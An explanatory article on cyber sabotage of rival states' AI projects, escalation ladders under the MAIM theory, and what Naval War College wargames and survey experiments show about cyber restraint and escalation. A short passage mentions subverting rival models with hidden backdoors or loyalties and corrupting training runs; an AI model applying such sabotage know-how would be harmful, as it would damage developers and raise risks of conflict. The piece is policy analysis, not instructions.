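# Cyber sabotage of rival AI projects in wargames

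## Cyber sabotage, escalation ladders and how wargames study them

Cyber sabotage of a rival's AI project is the use of computer operations to damage, corrupt or delay another state's work on advanced AI. It comes up mostly in discussions of a race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and systems beyond it. A state that falls behind may fear that the leader will become able to dominate everyone else, and could use cyber sabotage to try to slow the leader down without starting a war.

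Much of the evidence on how governments might handle that choice comes from wargames, in which people take the roles of opposing sides, make decisions and face the consequences. Some comes from tabletop exercises, a looser format in which participants talk through their response to a scenario, often with no live opponent. Researchers use games partly because there are few historical cases to study. States already compete in cyberspace, mostly through spying and "more rarely, sabotage", according to *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026), a study of AI systems that could run cyber operations on their own.

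### Sabotage, espionage and theft

Cyber espionage means observing or copying a rival's secrets. Spies want the victim's systems to keep running so they can keep collecting information, while saboteurs want the systems to run badly or stop. The same break-in can serve either purpose, so a victim who discovers an intruder may not know which to prepare for.

The most valuable secret at an AI company is usually a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. RAND, an American policy research institute, describes them as the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, and warns that anyone who obtains them can abuse the model almost without restraint. Copying the weights leaves the owner's copy intact and does not delay the company's next model, but it reduces the company's lead because the thief now has the same system. Under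 the definitions above, stealing weights is therefore a form of espionage.

Some strategists count the theft of model weights as covert sabotage, including the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A reader defending their scheme in the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* argues that theft narrows the gap that frightens the weaker state. A wargame tally that includes theft will show more sabotage than one that leaves it out, even if the players did the same things.

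*AI Integrity* (2026) distinguishes model sabotage, which degrades a model's capability, efficiency or reliability, from model subversion, which gives the model a hidden bias, backdoor or loyalty, and considers sabotage easier. Even a false claim of subversion might slow a rival. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that China could merely claim to have tampered with American training runs, and that the United States might then not trust its own models for sensitive work.

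### What sabotage costs the victim in time

AI projects depend on inputs that a rival could degrade. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) lists specialised chips, electricity, water, data sets and skilled staff, and includes cyber operations among the ways to degrade them. The wargames deal mainly with larger targets: a training run, a data center with its power and cooling, or the research network where staff keep their code and run experiments.

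During a training run, the long computation that produces a model, developers save the model's state at intervals so they can return a corrupted run to the last good save. They then lose the work done since that save, including any done before they noticed the damage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants governments to forestall smarter-than-human AI, expects the loss to be limited. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that developers track a model's performance closely during training and would plausibly notice interference long before the end. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have in mind a subtler attack that nobody detects until the finished model performs worse than expected, so the victim may have to write off the whole run. The length of the delay depends on how soon the victim notices, and neither side has measurements to offer.

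Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, claimed in April 2025 that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. Perrigo reported in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that Gladstone redacted the details, so outsiders cannot check the estimate or tell whether the attack would be a cyberattack. The reason the outage would last so long is easier to check. Manufacturers have multi-year backlogs for many critical parts, and most or all of the supply of some of them comes from China, which could hold back replacements.

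Physical attacks give a rough sense of the most damage sabotage could do. Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. In September the company still could not restore the resources and data it held only at those sites, although most customers had moved their work elsewhere, according to Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?*. The article also notes that damage to power or cooling can shut down a facility whose servers are intact. A successful cyberattack on those systems could therefore cause a long outage without destroying the building. If an attacker did destroy the building, PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026) estimates that constructing a new shell alone would take about 18 to 24 months. Waiting for a grid connection could add to that.

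The damage from an attack on the research network is the hardest to estimate. Staff can restore deleted code if the backups survive. Finding out what else the intruder touched may take longer, because a laboratory that can't trust its records has to check them before continuing its work.

In most of these cases the victim loses time but keeps the project. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could move its training to another facility. MIRI cites the best-known precedent, Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear enrichment plant and probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Whether a delay of weeks or months is worth the risk depends on how close the race is, which is one reason players in different scenarios may value the same attack differently.

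### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder ranks hostile acts from mild to severe, with each step called a rung. Nuclear rivals mapped the rungs leading to a launch so that neither side would misread the other. Hendrycks and his co-authors want AI powers to do the same, as part of their theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which holds that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

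| Rung | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on an AI developer's communications, staff devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Hidden interference with training runs; making chips fail more often; stealing model weights |
| Overt cyberattack | Visible cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that serve them; deleting code |
| Kinetic attack | Physical strikes, for instance by missile, on the same data centers or power plants |
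| Broader hostilities | Large attacks on many data centers; threats against targets unrelated to AI |

The rungs increase in both visibility and violence. An attacker on the covert rung hopes the victim will blame bad luck. The victim of an overt attack knows it was attacked, and a kinetic attack may kill people.

A state has reasons to climb such a ladder slowly. MIRI observes that a small attack gives the target a chance to back down, and that an attacker unsure whether a small attack will work can try it before risking a larger one. Delaney thinks gradual escalation can also show a rival where the limits lie when the two governments have never agreed on any. These benefits depend on the lower rungs working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers a future in which AI projects are very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage. A state that wanted to stop a rival could then threaten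 it only with missiles, and might hit the wrong data center because it had misjudged where the rival was training its best system.

Delaney draws the ladder differently. He starts with cyberattacks on training runs and data centers, without separating hidden ones from open ones. Next come unattributed physical sabotage by hired criminals, assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, tactical nuclear strikes and finally a nuclear detonation high in the atmosphere to wreck electronics across the country. He expects China to be much less likely to choose the later steps. People can also disagree about how serious the acts on a single rung are. The overt rung in *Superintelligence Strategy* covers both deleting a company's code and attacking a power plant, and a government might treat them very differently if the plant also served a city.

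Covert sabotage sits well below war on both lists, partly because the attacker can deny it. Training runs vary and sometimes go wrong on their own, so sabotage can pass for an ordinary failure. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect some attacks of this kind to cause very little diplomatic fallout. A victim who finds clear signs of intrusion must still work out who did it and with what confidence, which is known as attribution. Wildeford and Delaney expect AI to make attribution harder, since an attacker could use it to imitate another country's coding style and habits.

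Cyber sabotage also damages data and machines rather than people. A government faces less pressure to answer with force when none of its citizens have died, and it has less reason to retaliate if engineers can restore the system from a backup. Delaney also describes cyberattacks as already normal between states, while physical strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects lie far outside accepted conduct.

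These advantages also limit what covert sabotage can achieve. If the victim mistakes the damage for a software fault, it receives no warning, so the attack does little to persuade it to stop. If the victim can undo the damage quickly, the attacker gains little time.

### How a wargame produces evidence

Wargame designers write a scenario, assign the roles and decide what the players know. The players then choose their moves, somebody determines the results, and the next round starts from there. The evidence is mainly the players' choices and the reasons they give for them. The results of a move come from the designers' assumptions, so a game in which sabotage delays a rival by a year does not show that real sabotage would.

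How players choose their moves affects what researchers can learn from a wargame. In free play, players can attempt anything they can describe. They may come up with moves the designers never thought of, but the moves are hard to classify and compare across games. With a fixed menu, researchers can count how often teams pick each option, but the menu also influences what they pick. Some teams that would never have thought of corrupting a training run will do it if it is listed, and a menu with nothing between a diplomatic protest and a missile strike will push players towards one of the two.

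Adjudication is the process of determining what a move in a game achieves, by rules, dice or a facilitator's judgment. In games about covert action, it also determines what the victim finds out. If the facilitator rules that an attack worked and nobody noticed, the victim has nothing to retaliate against. A low rate of retaliation in such a game may therefore come mostly from the rulings, not the players' caution.

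A single run of a wargame is very weak evidence of how often teams would make a given choice. One team's decision may reflect a forceful player, an odd ruling in an earlier round or a shortage of time. Repeating the game helps, but slowly. Suppose that ten independent teams suffer the same cyberattack and none retaliates. If the true chance of retaliation is *p*, the chance of seeing no retaliation in ten games is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which drops to 5% only when *p* is about 0.26. Ten games without retaliation are therefore still compatible with victims who retaliate a quarter of the time. By the same calculation, one game without retaliation is compatible with a retaliation rate as high as 95%. The sample size is the number of teams, since five players who agree on a joint answer have made one decision.

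Randomization helps researchers identify what caused a difference in teams' responses. A researcher can tell half the teams, chosen at random, that a cyberattack shut down a power station and the other half that a missile did, with everything else the same. If their responses differ by more than chance would explain, the means of attack caused the difference. Without random assignment, teams that faced cyberattacks might also have had different scenarios, facilitators or levels of experience. No design fully reproduces a real crisis, in which decision-makers would be held responsible for deaths.

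Few reports on AI wargames give figures that would support this sort of analysis. MIRI, for example, says only that covert sabotage between the United States and China was common in two AI tabletop exercises, and acknowledges that the sample is limited.

Games about cyber operations have further problems, which Nina Kollars and Benjamin Schechter of the US Naval War College describe in the Atlantic Council's *Pathologies of Obfuscation* (2021), building on an older catalogue of the ways wargames fail. They begin with the pace of change in cyberspace. The designer of a naval game can assume that the ocean will behave as it did last time, but in a cyber game the hardware, software, laws and institutions may all have changed since the previous run. The college ran a game on critical infrastructure in 2017 and again in 2019, and in under two years the financial sector had moved quickly to cloud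 computing. Researchers who compare two such runs cannot easily tell a change in players' judgment from a change in the world the game represents.

Wargame designers also lack agreed data on what cyberattacks do. They can look up a missile's range and its chance of hitting, but knowledge about cyber tools is scattered among security firms, hackers and classified government programs, so an adjudicator often has to invent an effect on the spot. Kollars and Schechter warn that errors in these effects give players too much or too little confidence in cyber moves. Most cyber experts know only one part of the field and speak its jargon, which causes problems when they serve as players or adjudicators. A scenario can also mislead players if it presents cyberspace as the only place where anything happens, because they will naturally act there.

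Kollars and Schechter recommend that designers be open about how a game decides cyber effects and give players simplified tools they can grasp quickly. Some designers already use menus of attacks and defenses, or cards that players use up to launch an attack. These keep the game moving but do not supply the missing data. Data on AI sabotage are even scarcer. There are estimates for data centers, such as Gladstone's, but little more than argument for training runs. Games are therefore a better guide to whether players choose sabotage, given what they have been told about it, than to whether it would work.

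### Two claims inside "less escalatory"

Analysts often describe cyberattacks as less escalatory than physical ones. This description combines two claims, that states use cyberattacks readily and that victims do not retaliate strongly. Either could be true without the other, since players might launch cyberattacks freely and meet a fierce response, or hold back for fear of a response that would never have come.

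Government statements and actions do not settle either claim. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* predicts that AI will make damaging cyberattacks cheaper and easier, but that fear of escalation will continue to restrain states. On how victims might respond, Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a clear US strategy for deterring theft of model weights or attacks on AI infrastructure a significant gap, and suggests committing in advance to responses such as economic sanctions. A player acting as US president therefore has a very general nuclear warning to go by, but little guidance on how to respond to a corrupted training run.

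A game can test whether states use cyberattacks readily only if players can choose among cyber operations, other hostile acts and doing nothing. It can test whether victims hold back only if players are attacked, have some idea who was responsible and have the means to respond. The second test also needs a baseline for judging how strong the response is, ideally how similar teams respond to the same damage from a physical attack. Many designs can test only one of the two. If the organizers script the attack, the players' behavior is evidence only about how victims respond. If players sabotage each other constantly but the facilitator never lets anyone discover it, the game can show how readily they attack but not whether they would retaliate.

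## Naval War College games on cyber operations in a crisis

Researchers at the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, have spent more than a decade studying whether wargame players use cyberattacks in a crisis. Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist who taught there and now directs the wargaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution, has published much of what they found. She compared six large games that the college held from 2011 to 2016, and later designed a smaller game with two colleagues. In that game, 115 teams played nearly identical versions. The games simulated military crises rather than AI races, but they bear on both claims implied by "less escalatory" because players had to decide whether to launch cyberattacks and, in the older games, how to respond to them.

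### Six games from 2011 to 2016

Each of the older games put 150 to 200 US government experts and senior leaders into a crisis with a foreign adversary. Players could freely use diplomacy, economic pressure and military force. The college changed the adversary, the intensity of the crisis and the players between games, and the designers made the cyber capabilities more elaborate as real ones developed.

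Schneider reported in *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* (2018) that players' use of those capabilities hardly changed. In five of the six games, they launched offensive cyber operations only after destructive attacks with conventional weapons. They were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to launch a cyberattack, or even to use hacking to support an information campaign. They repeatedly cited the risk of escalation, and some feared that a cyberattack could "lead to nuclear war".

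Players were just as passive when the adversary used cyberattacks. It launched large ones in all six games, some with what Schneider calls nuclear effects in allied countries, and no US team responded. The organizers told the players who had attacked them, so doubt about attribution cannot explain this. Schneider thinks that information should have primed them to retaliate. One player explained that "this is cyber—it's different psychologically."

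Six games without retaliation are compatible with a true retaliation rate as high as 39%. The games also had no physical attack for comparison, so they cannot show how much of the players' restraint came from tolerance of cyberattacks in particular and how much from a wish to avoid escalation of any kind. The players were not generally timid, though, since they went on nuclear alert and fought with conventional weapons.

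The players held back their own cyberattacks because they thought these would provoke a dangerous response, yet they did not respond that way when they suffered severe cyberattacks themselves. The games therefore support the claim that victims show restraint, at least when the victims are American officials in a game, but they are evidence against the claim that attackers see cyber as a safe option.

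Michael Fischerkeller, a defense researcher, draws on the games in *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* (2021) to warn US policymakers not to count on cyberattacks to calm a crisis. He quotes Schneider's fuller 2017 paper on the games, *Cyber and Crisis Escalation*, which reports that players generally viewed cyber operations "as highly escalatory". His warning also rests partly on the fact that no two nuclear-armed equals have ever used cyberattacks on each other during a military crisis. He thinks the fear of escalation is well founded because the attacker may not understand the target system, the damage may spread to connected networks, and local destruction may cause failures elsewhere. A government under pressure is more likely to see such an accident as deliberate.

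Attackers in recent wars have launched cyberattacks at different points. Russia launched them before it invaded Georgia and Ukraine, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Hamas launched its first ones twelve minutes after its assault on Israel began in October 2023, and Israel appears to have waited nearly a week after its first airstrikes on Iran in June 2025 before any major cyberattack. Fear of escalation poorly explains the delay in the last two cases, since the attacker had already started a war. The wish to preserve surprise explains it better, because cyberattacks before an invasion can warn the victim, as Russia's did in Ukraine.

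The exception among the six games was one in which the leader of the US team followed a strategy of "escalate to dominate". This leader launched early cyberattacks on a series of domestic and military targets to prepare the way for a large conventional offensive. Schneider concludes that a leader's personality and appetite for risk strongly affect when a state uses cyberattacks, and she suggested in 2018 that the Trump administration might be less restrained than Obama's. One game cannot show how common such leaders are, but it does show that the format allowed an early strike, so the players in the other five games chose to be cautious.

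### Possible reasons for the restraint

Schneider wrote about the games in answer to Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict. Healey had cited a debate inside the Obama administration as a documented case of cyber deterrence, because some officials opposed a cyberattack on the grounds that the United States had more to lose from an exchange. Schneider doubted that deterrence was the right word. Players in her games held back against every adversary, even though the adversaries had very different cyber, conventional and nuclear forces. If the adversary's threats had caused the restraint, it should have varied with the adversary. She instead proposed causes on the American side, as hypotheses that the games could not settle.

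Restraint may be specific to the United States. The country relies heavily on vulnerable networks and has overwhelming conventional strength, so its leaders have little reason to start an exchange of cyberattacks when they could use sanctions or bombers. The same strength would let them absorb a cyberattack without responding. Games with only American players cannot test this hypothesis. The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, summarized other research that found actors in crises generally turned to military, economic or diplomatic measures before cyber ones. Authoritarian regimes still escalated to cyber measures 35% of the time, against 18% for democracies. Restraint may therefore be general but weaker among authoritarian governments, which would matter in any scenario that includes China.

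Another hypothesis is that officials have extended the taboo on nuclear weapons to cyberattacks. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, long oversaw cyber operations too, and officials became used to speaking of "strategic" cyber weapons. This could explain why players were slow to attack, but not why they failed to retaliate, since a state would be expected to respond to a nuclear strike. Schneider calls the lack of response the more puzzling result. Her later game also gives reason to doubt the hypothesis, because most teams that had a cyber weapon aimed at the enemy's nuclear command system used it once the crisis became severe, and a taboo borrowed from nuclear weapons should be strongest there.

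Schneider's remaining hypothesis is that cyberattacks do not provoke the gut reaction that a physical threat does. If so, victims outside the United States should show restraint too. In The Record's *Wargames director Jackie Schneider on why cyber is one of 'the most interesting scholarly puzzles'*, she argues that even in the worst case, somebody has to work out whether the damage was an accident, a fault or an attack, and that the time this takes creates emotional distance that leaves room for calmer choices. She found that cyber and nuclear specialists played crises in much the same way, so expertise seems to make little difference.

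The emotional explanation fits the victims better than the other two explanations do, but its claim about tracing the cause cannot apply to the 2011–2016 games, because the organizers had already named the attacker. Survey experiments are a better way to test its remaining claim, that virtual damage feels less threatening than physical damage.

Players may also have become resigned to cyberattacks. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) reports on 394 plays of a different game. Players threatened retaliation far less often over cyberattacks than over physical ones, although the threats worked about equally well against both.

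### A game with controlled conditions

The older games varied too much for Schneider to isolate a cause, so she built the International Crisis Wargame with Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer of the Naval War College. Every team in it faced the same crisis, and only the cyber information differed. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer 2023) used the game to study whether hacking nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would undermine strategic stability. NC3 consists of the sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order or forbid a launch. The paper defines strategic stability, following the nuclear scholar James Acton, as the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first.

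A team of four to six players acted as the cabinet of a country called Our State and divided roles such as head of state and defense minister among themselves. Our State and its neighbor, Other State, were equal in every respect, each with an advanced economy, strong conventional forces and nuclear weapons. In the opening scenario, Other State stirs up a revolt in the Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State, declares the region its own and threatens to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the later, more intense scenario, Other State invades, mobilizes its nuclear forces and considers using them first.

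For each scenario, the team wrote a response plan in which it chose from a list of sixteen actions and explained its aims. Each player then filled in a survey. The session took about three hours. Nobody played Other State or adjudicated the results, so all teams began the second scenario from the same position, whatever they had done in the first.

The organizers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions: an exploit that gave it access to Other State's NC3, a vulnerability that gave Other State access to its own, both, or neither. The exploit had a high probability of success and would cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown time. It was relatively covert, though Other State might eventually identify the attacker, and nobody knew how long the access would last. The vulnerability handout used almost the same words with the roles reversed.

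Schneider and colleagues admit that a real cyber weapon this powerful is unlikely unless the victim had built a highly centralized system with very few backups. They made it this strong on purpose, because if even an extreme weapon made no difference to the players, a weaker one could hardly matter. The design therefore suits the question of whether cyber capabilities can change behavior at all, but is much less suited to estimating how often real governments would use the less certain tools they have.

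The game tested three hypotheses:

- Uncertainty breeds fear. A government that suspects its nuclear network is compromised may fire before it loses the chance. It may also take risky precautions, such as putting forces on alert, letting computers launch weapons automatically or giving junior commanders advance authority to launch (predelegation). Teams with a vulnerability should then be the most dangerous.
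- Uncertainty breeds caution. A government unsure of its own systems avoids a confrontation, so teams with a vulnerability should be the most restrained.
- Misplaced certainty breeds aggression. A government sure that its cyber weapon will work attacks more boldly, so teams with an exploit should be the most dangerous. They should also be the most likely to attempt counterforce, meaning attacks on the enemy's nuclear weapons and the systems that control them.

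The researchers ran the game twelve times, in the United States, Norway, Argentina, Thailand and online, with 580 players in all. About 71% were American and 56% had at least fifteen years' professional experience, but the group also included students and Silicon Valley technology workers. The researchers call the design quasi-experimental. They assigned the conditions at random but did not select the players at random, and players were often attending another event at the host institution.

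This kind of game holds people's attention better than a survey. In the online version, 97.5% of players correctly answered questions about the scenario's content, compared with 73% of people the researchers surveyed using the same scenario.

### What the teams chose

In the opening scenario, most teams relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive preparations, and none used nuclear weapons. Forty percent of teams planned cyberattacks on military targets, 30% planned them on civilian targets, and 33% put nuclear forces on alert. The officials in the 2011–2016 games were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to launch cyberattacks, but the teams in this game were at least as willing to launch cyberattacks. The crises and players differed too much for this to prove that attitudes changed over time, but it does mean that the earlier players' caution about cyberattacks is not a general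 rule.

Once Other State invaded, the teams used force widely. Air attacks appeared in 85% of the plans, naval attacks in 78% and special forces operations in 88%. Even then most teams wanted to restore the old borders. Only 37% planned an invasion of their own and 9% used nuclear weapons. The cyber conditions made a large difference to what the teams did with nuclear forces:

| Condition | Nuclear alert, opening scenario | Cyberattack on enemy NC3, invasion scenario | Nuclear use, invasion scenario |
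|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Just over 30% (both groups without an exploit combined) | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Just over 30% (both groups without an exploit combined) | 0% |

These percentages describe teams. There were 115, or just under 30 in each condition if the groups were about equal. The 21% and 11% for nuclear use would then be about six teams and three, a difference that could easily be luck. The difference between teams with and without an exploit is much less likely to be luck. If the exploit had no effect, the chance that all of the nuclear attacks would come from teams that had one is well below 1%.

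The games found little support for the fear hypothesis. No team cited worry about a hacked nuclear network in its plan as its reason for using nuclear weapons. As the caution hypothesis predicts, many players on teams with a vulnerability and no exploit said that the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear use (60% in the opening scenario and 48% in the invasion). Some doubted that their weapons would work, and one team wrote that it had to avoid nuclear war because the enemy could reach its command system but it could not reach the enemy's.

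However, caution also led several teams to take the dangerous step of trying to protect their ability to retaliate by taking the decision away from the leadership. One planned a "dead hand", which launches a response even after the leaders have lost control, and another wanted to make its nuclear command autonomous. A team with both an exploit and a vulnerability authorized lower-level commanders to launch nuclear weapons in response to either a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on NC3. Under that order, a hacker who meant only to spy or to buy time could have set off a nuclear war. Of the study's results, this one is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that victims stay calm, because the team had committed itself in advance to nuclear retaliation.

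### Confidence as the greater danger

How the teams used their own cyber weapons fits the certainty hypothesis. In the opening scenario, 45% of the teams with only an exploit used it. Teams that also had a vulnerability used their exploit about half as often, and 23% of that group said in the survey that the vulnerability had restrained their use of cyber. Fear of retaliation in kind thus had some effect while the stakes were low. That effect disappeared in the invasion, when the teams that could suffer the same attack were the most likely to launch it. Some of them said they had to act because they assumed the enemy was already inside their system.

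The most common reason players gave for attacking NC3 was to limit Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Many also described the exploit as a "less escalatory option" than air strikes or an invasion, because it was harder to see and trace. Officials in the older games had rejected this view of cyberattacks. Here it led players to disable an opponent's nuclear command during a war, which the opponent could easily have read as preparation for a nuclear strike.

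The exploit also seems to have encouraged attacks by other means. In the invasion scenario, 43 teams described a counterforce campaign in their written plans, and 39 of them included a cyberattack on NC3. Nineteen of those combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes on nuclear sites. One team proposed to hack the command system, destroy the weapons with conventional strikes, retake the lost territory and force Other State to surrender. None of the four teams that planned counterforce without the cyberattack had received an exploit. Schneider and colleagues conclude that this kind of overconfidence, which leads states into more aggressive campaigns against nuclear forces, is a greater danger to stability than the spread of automation and predelegation.

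The teams without the exploit give better evidence of overconfidence than the teams with it, whom the organizers had told that it would probably work. Although their handout said that they had no access to Other State's NC3, just over 30% of the teams without the exploit planned to attack it, and some made the attack the center of their strategy. The handout may have prompted the idea by drawing every team's attention to nuclear networks, but it gave these teams no information about what such an attack could do, so their belief that it would succeed was their own. Other teams planned to repair their vulnerability although the organizers had told them that nobody knew how.

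Differences in the wording of the handouts could explain part of the difference in effect between the exploit and the vulnerability. Players learned as a fact that they had an exploit, but they heard of their own vulnerability through intelligence reports about what Other State believed it could do. Players may also have acted on the exploit and not the vulnerability because only the exploit gave them a new option, without being any more confident.

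The game does not show how a victim of a cyberattack responds, because the vulnerability was only a threat and no team suffered an attack. Teams that attacked NC3 also did not learn how Other State would have responded. Schneider and colleagues chose a single move without an opponent so that they could compare teams directly. They note that many players thought ahead anyway, writing plans in the form "if Other State does this, we do that" or saving the exploit for later.

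*A Lot of Cyber Fizzle But Not A Lot of Bang* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2022) is their earlier paper on the same series of games. It found, by contrast, that cyber operations had little influence on the overall violence of the crises. Teams used them before the war mainly to shape public narratives alongside diplomacy, and during it to support military operations. The two papers are compatible if ordinary cyber operations matter little and a weapon expected to disarm the enemy matters a great deal. On that reading, players' willingness to attack depends more on what they expect the attack to achieve than on whether it is a cyberattack.

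The two countries in the game had equal power, so the researchers also asked players in the surveys what they would have done against a stronger or a weaker opponent. In each case, at least 40% said they would have used cyber operations more. These answers were hypothetical, but they suggest that equal power may have limited cyber use. Rivals in an AI race would worry about becoming unequal, and it is unclear whether restraint would survive that worry.

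### From nuclear networks to data centers

Schneider began this work expecting uncertainty to be the main way cyberattacks lead to war, but has since changed her mind. In Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), she says that uncertainty about cyber made her players slower and more anxious, while giving them cyber capabilities made them more confident. She now worries most about networks whose design lets an attacker feel sure of success. In her example of data centers, an attacker may be confident enough to try to blind a state with a first strike if its military data sit in a few large centers, but would be unsure of success if the data were kept in many places.

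Commercial cloud companies partly avoid this problem by keeping copies in several data centers, though Schneider points out that more sites also give hackers more ways in. A large training run is harder to spread out or duplicate than a collection of files. If her account is right, an AI developer that depends on one enormous site is the kind of target that made her players bold. Applying her account to AI projects in peacetime is an inference, because her players were in the middle of an invasion and she was talking about military intelligence.

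The Naval War College's Cyber & Innovation Policy Institute has named "Data Center Warfare" as its research direction for 2027, according to the college's *Cyber & Innovation Policy Institute Holds Multilateral Undersea Infrastructure Wargame* (2026). Its researchers plan to study the strategic implications of data centers as targets, their physical and digital weaknesses, and how US and allied forces should take them into account. Two members of the institute, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, have already written about defending AI infrastructure in *Data Center Warfare* (2026).

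Vogt and Kollars also helped run the institute's game in Honolulu in March 2026, in which about 20 American, Australian and Japanese participants dealt with sabotage of undersea communications cables. The game revealed weaknesses in the cable network and ways for allies to complicate an attacker's plans. A similar game about data centers would help defenders, but it would not show whether a government would retaliate after its training run failed.

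## Experiments comparing cyberattacks with other kinds of attack

The older Naval War College games offered no physical attack for comparison, but other researchers have built such comparisons into their experiments. Some gave cyber options to only half of their players. Others told different people about the same damage and changed only the weapon that caused it.

### Cyber options in a crisis between equals

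Benjamin Jensen, a professor who teaches strategy to US Marine officers, began with Island Intercept, a game he designed with the political scientist David Banks. Military officers and students played China or the United States in a growing dispute over the South China Sea. They often tried to calm the crisis and rarely launched offensive cyber operations. Players on the Chinese side mostly used hacking to spy on American intentions, and then waited.

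Jensen and Banks turned the scenario into a survey of 800 people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They reported in The Monkey Cage that about 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% preferred an offensive cyber operation. Every respondent had cyber options, so these figures can't show whether having them made anyone less likely to escalate.

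Jensen and Brandon Valeriano, a scholar of cyber conflict, tested that in an experiment described in *De-escalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* (2022). In live sessions, they gave 400 people a packet modelled on briefing papers for the US National Security Council. Just over half were students in advanced politics courses, 100 served in the armed forces and 40 worked on foreign policy in government. The packet described a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Green and Purple. Participants gave their first reaction and then picked three responses from a menu of diplomatic, informational, military and economic actions, ranked from mild to severe.

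The researchers varied two things at random. Half of the participants could also choose from a second set of 24 cyber actions, which the designers rated as severe as the 24 conventional ones. Half believed that Purple's cyber operations had played a part in the crisis. This gave four groups of 100 people, so the counts below are also percentages. The last column shows how many people made a plan with above-average total severity.

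| Group | De-escalate | Respond in proportion | Escalate | Undecided | Harsher plan than average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspects Purple of hacking, has cyber options | 41 | 51 | 5 | 3 | 29 |
| Suspects Purple of hacking, has no cyber options | 44 | 46 | 3 | 7 | 48 |
| Sees no sign of hacking, has cyber options | 57 | 35 | 7 | 1 | 30 |
| Sees no sign of hacking, has no cyber options | 28 | 67 | 5 | 0 | 41 |

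Only 20 of the 400 participants wanted to escalate at first, and having cyber options made no visible difference to that number. Among participants who saw no sign of hacking by Purple, 57 with cyber options wanted to de-escalate, compared with 28 without them. Among those who suspected Purple of hacking, the figures were 41 and 44, so the effect disappeared. A government that has just discovered sabotage would be in the same position as the participants who suspected hacking.

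The participants' finished plans give more support than their first reactions to the idea that cyber options calm a crisis. Of those who suspected Purple, 29 with cyber options and 48 without them made a harsher plan than average. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if everyone answered independently, but the participants sat in small teams and may have influenced each other. Valeriano and Jensen trust the first reactions more because those reactions capture an attitude. The plans seem a better guide to what a government would do, since officials also choose from a list of prepared options.

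Participants who replaced a conventional action with a cyber one usually picked something mild. Some used up an old hacking tool to disrupt Purple's networks as a warning. Others misused individual soldiers' personal data instead of staging a show of force with ships and aircraft. Disabling a data center would be much more serious. How moderate the plans with cyber options appear also depends on the designers' severity ratings. If Purple's leaders would be angrier about stolen identities than about a naval patrol, those plans were less moderate than the ratings suggest.

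Valeriano and Jensen attribute the choice of mild tools to what a state loses by using good ones. Attacking through a hidden weakness reveals it, and the victim can then close it, so the attacker loses both the weapon and a place from which to spy. They expected people to accept that loss more readily when the rival had shown no cyber activity of its own. Among participants with cyber options, escalatory responses involved cyber 11 times out of 21 when they saw no sign of hacking and 6 times out of 35 when they suspected it. These small numbers suggest that a victim of hacking may be less inclined to use cyberattacks than a state that moves first.

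*How Cyber Operations can Reduce Escalation Pressures* (Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt, 2024) reports experimental wargames between equally powerful rivals in which players without cyber options took more conventional and more escalatory actions, whether or not a cyberattack had set off the crisis.

A larger survey by Jensen and Valeriano gives much weaker support. For the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019), the polling company YouGov presented the crisis between Green and Purple to about 1,000 adults in each of three countries, the United States, Russia and Israel. Across the three countries, 46.0% of the people with cyber options wanted to de-escalate, compared with 45.4% of those without. The shares who wanted to escalate were 10.4% and 10.3%, respectively.

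Jensen and Valeriano report an effect only in Russia, where 53% of respondents wanted to de-escalate when they had cyber options and 49% when they didn't, a gap small enough to be chance. Responses differed far more by nationality, with 15.8% of Russians, 9.9% of Americans and 5.5% of Israelis wanting to escalate. The chi-square of 108.6 printed under the results by treatment is exactly the value given by the three countries' totals alone, so it confirms that the countries differ but is no evidence that cyber options changed anyone's overall approach.

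Having cyber options did change how people carried out that approach. Among Americans who wanted a proportional response, about 42% of those without cyber options chose a show of military force, compared with about 27% of those with them. Some of that difference may arise just because people with more options spread their choices among them.

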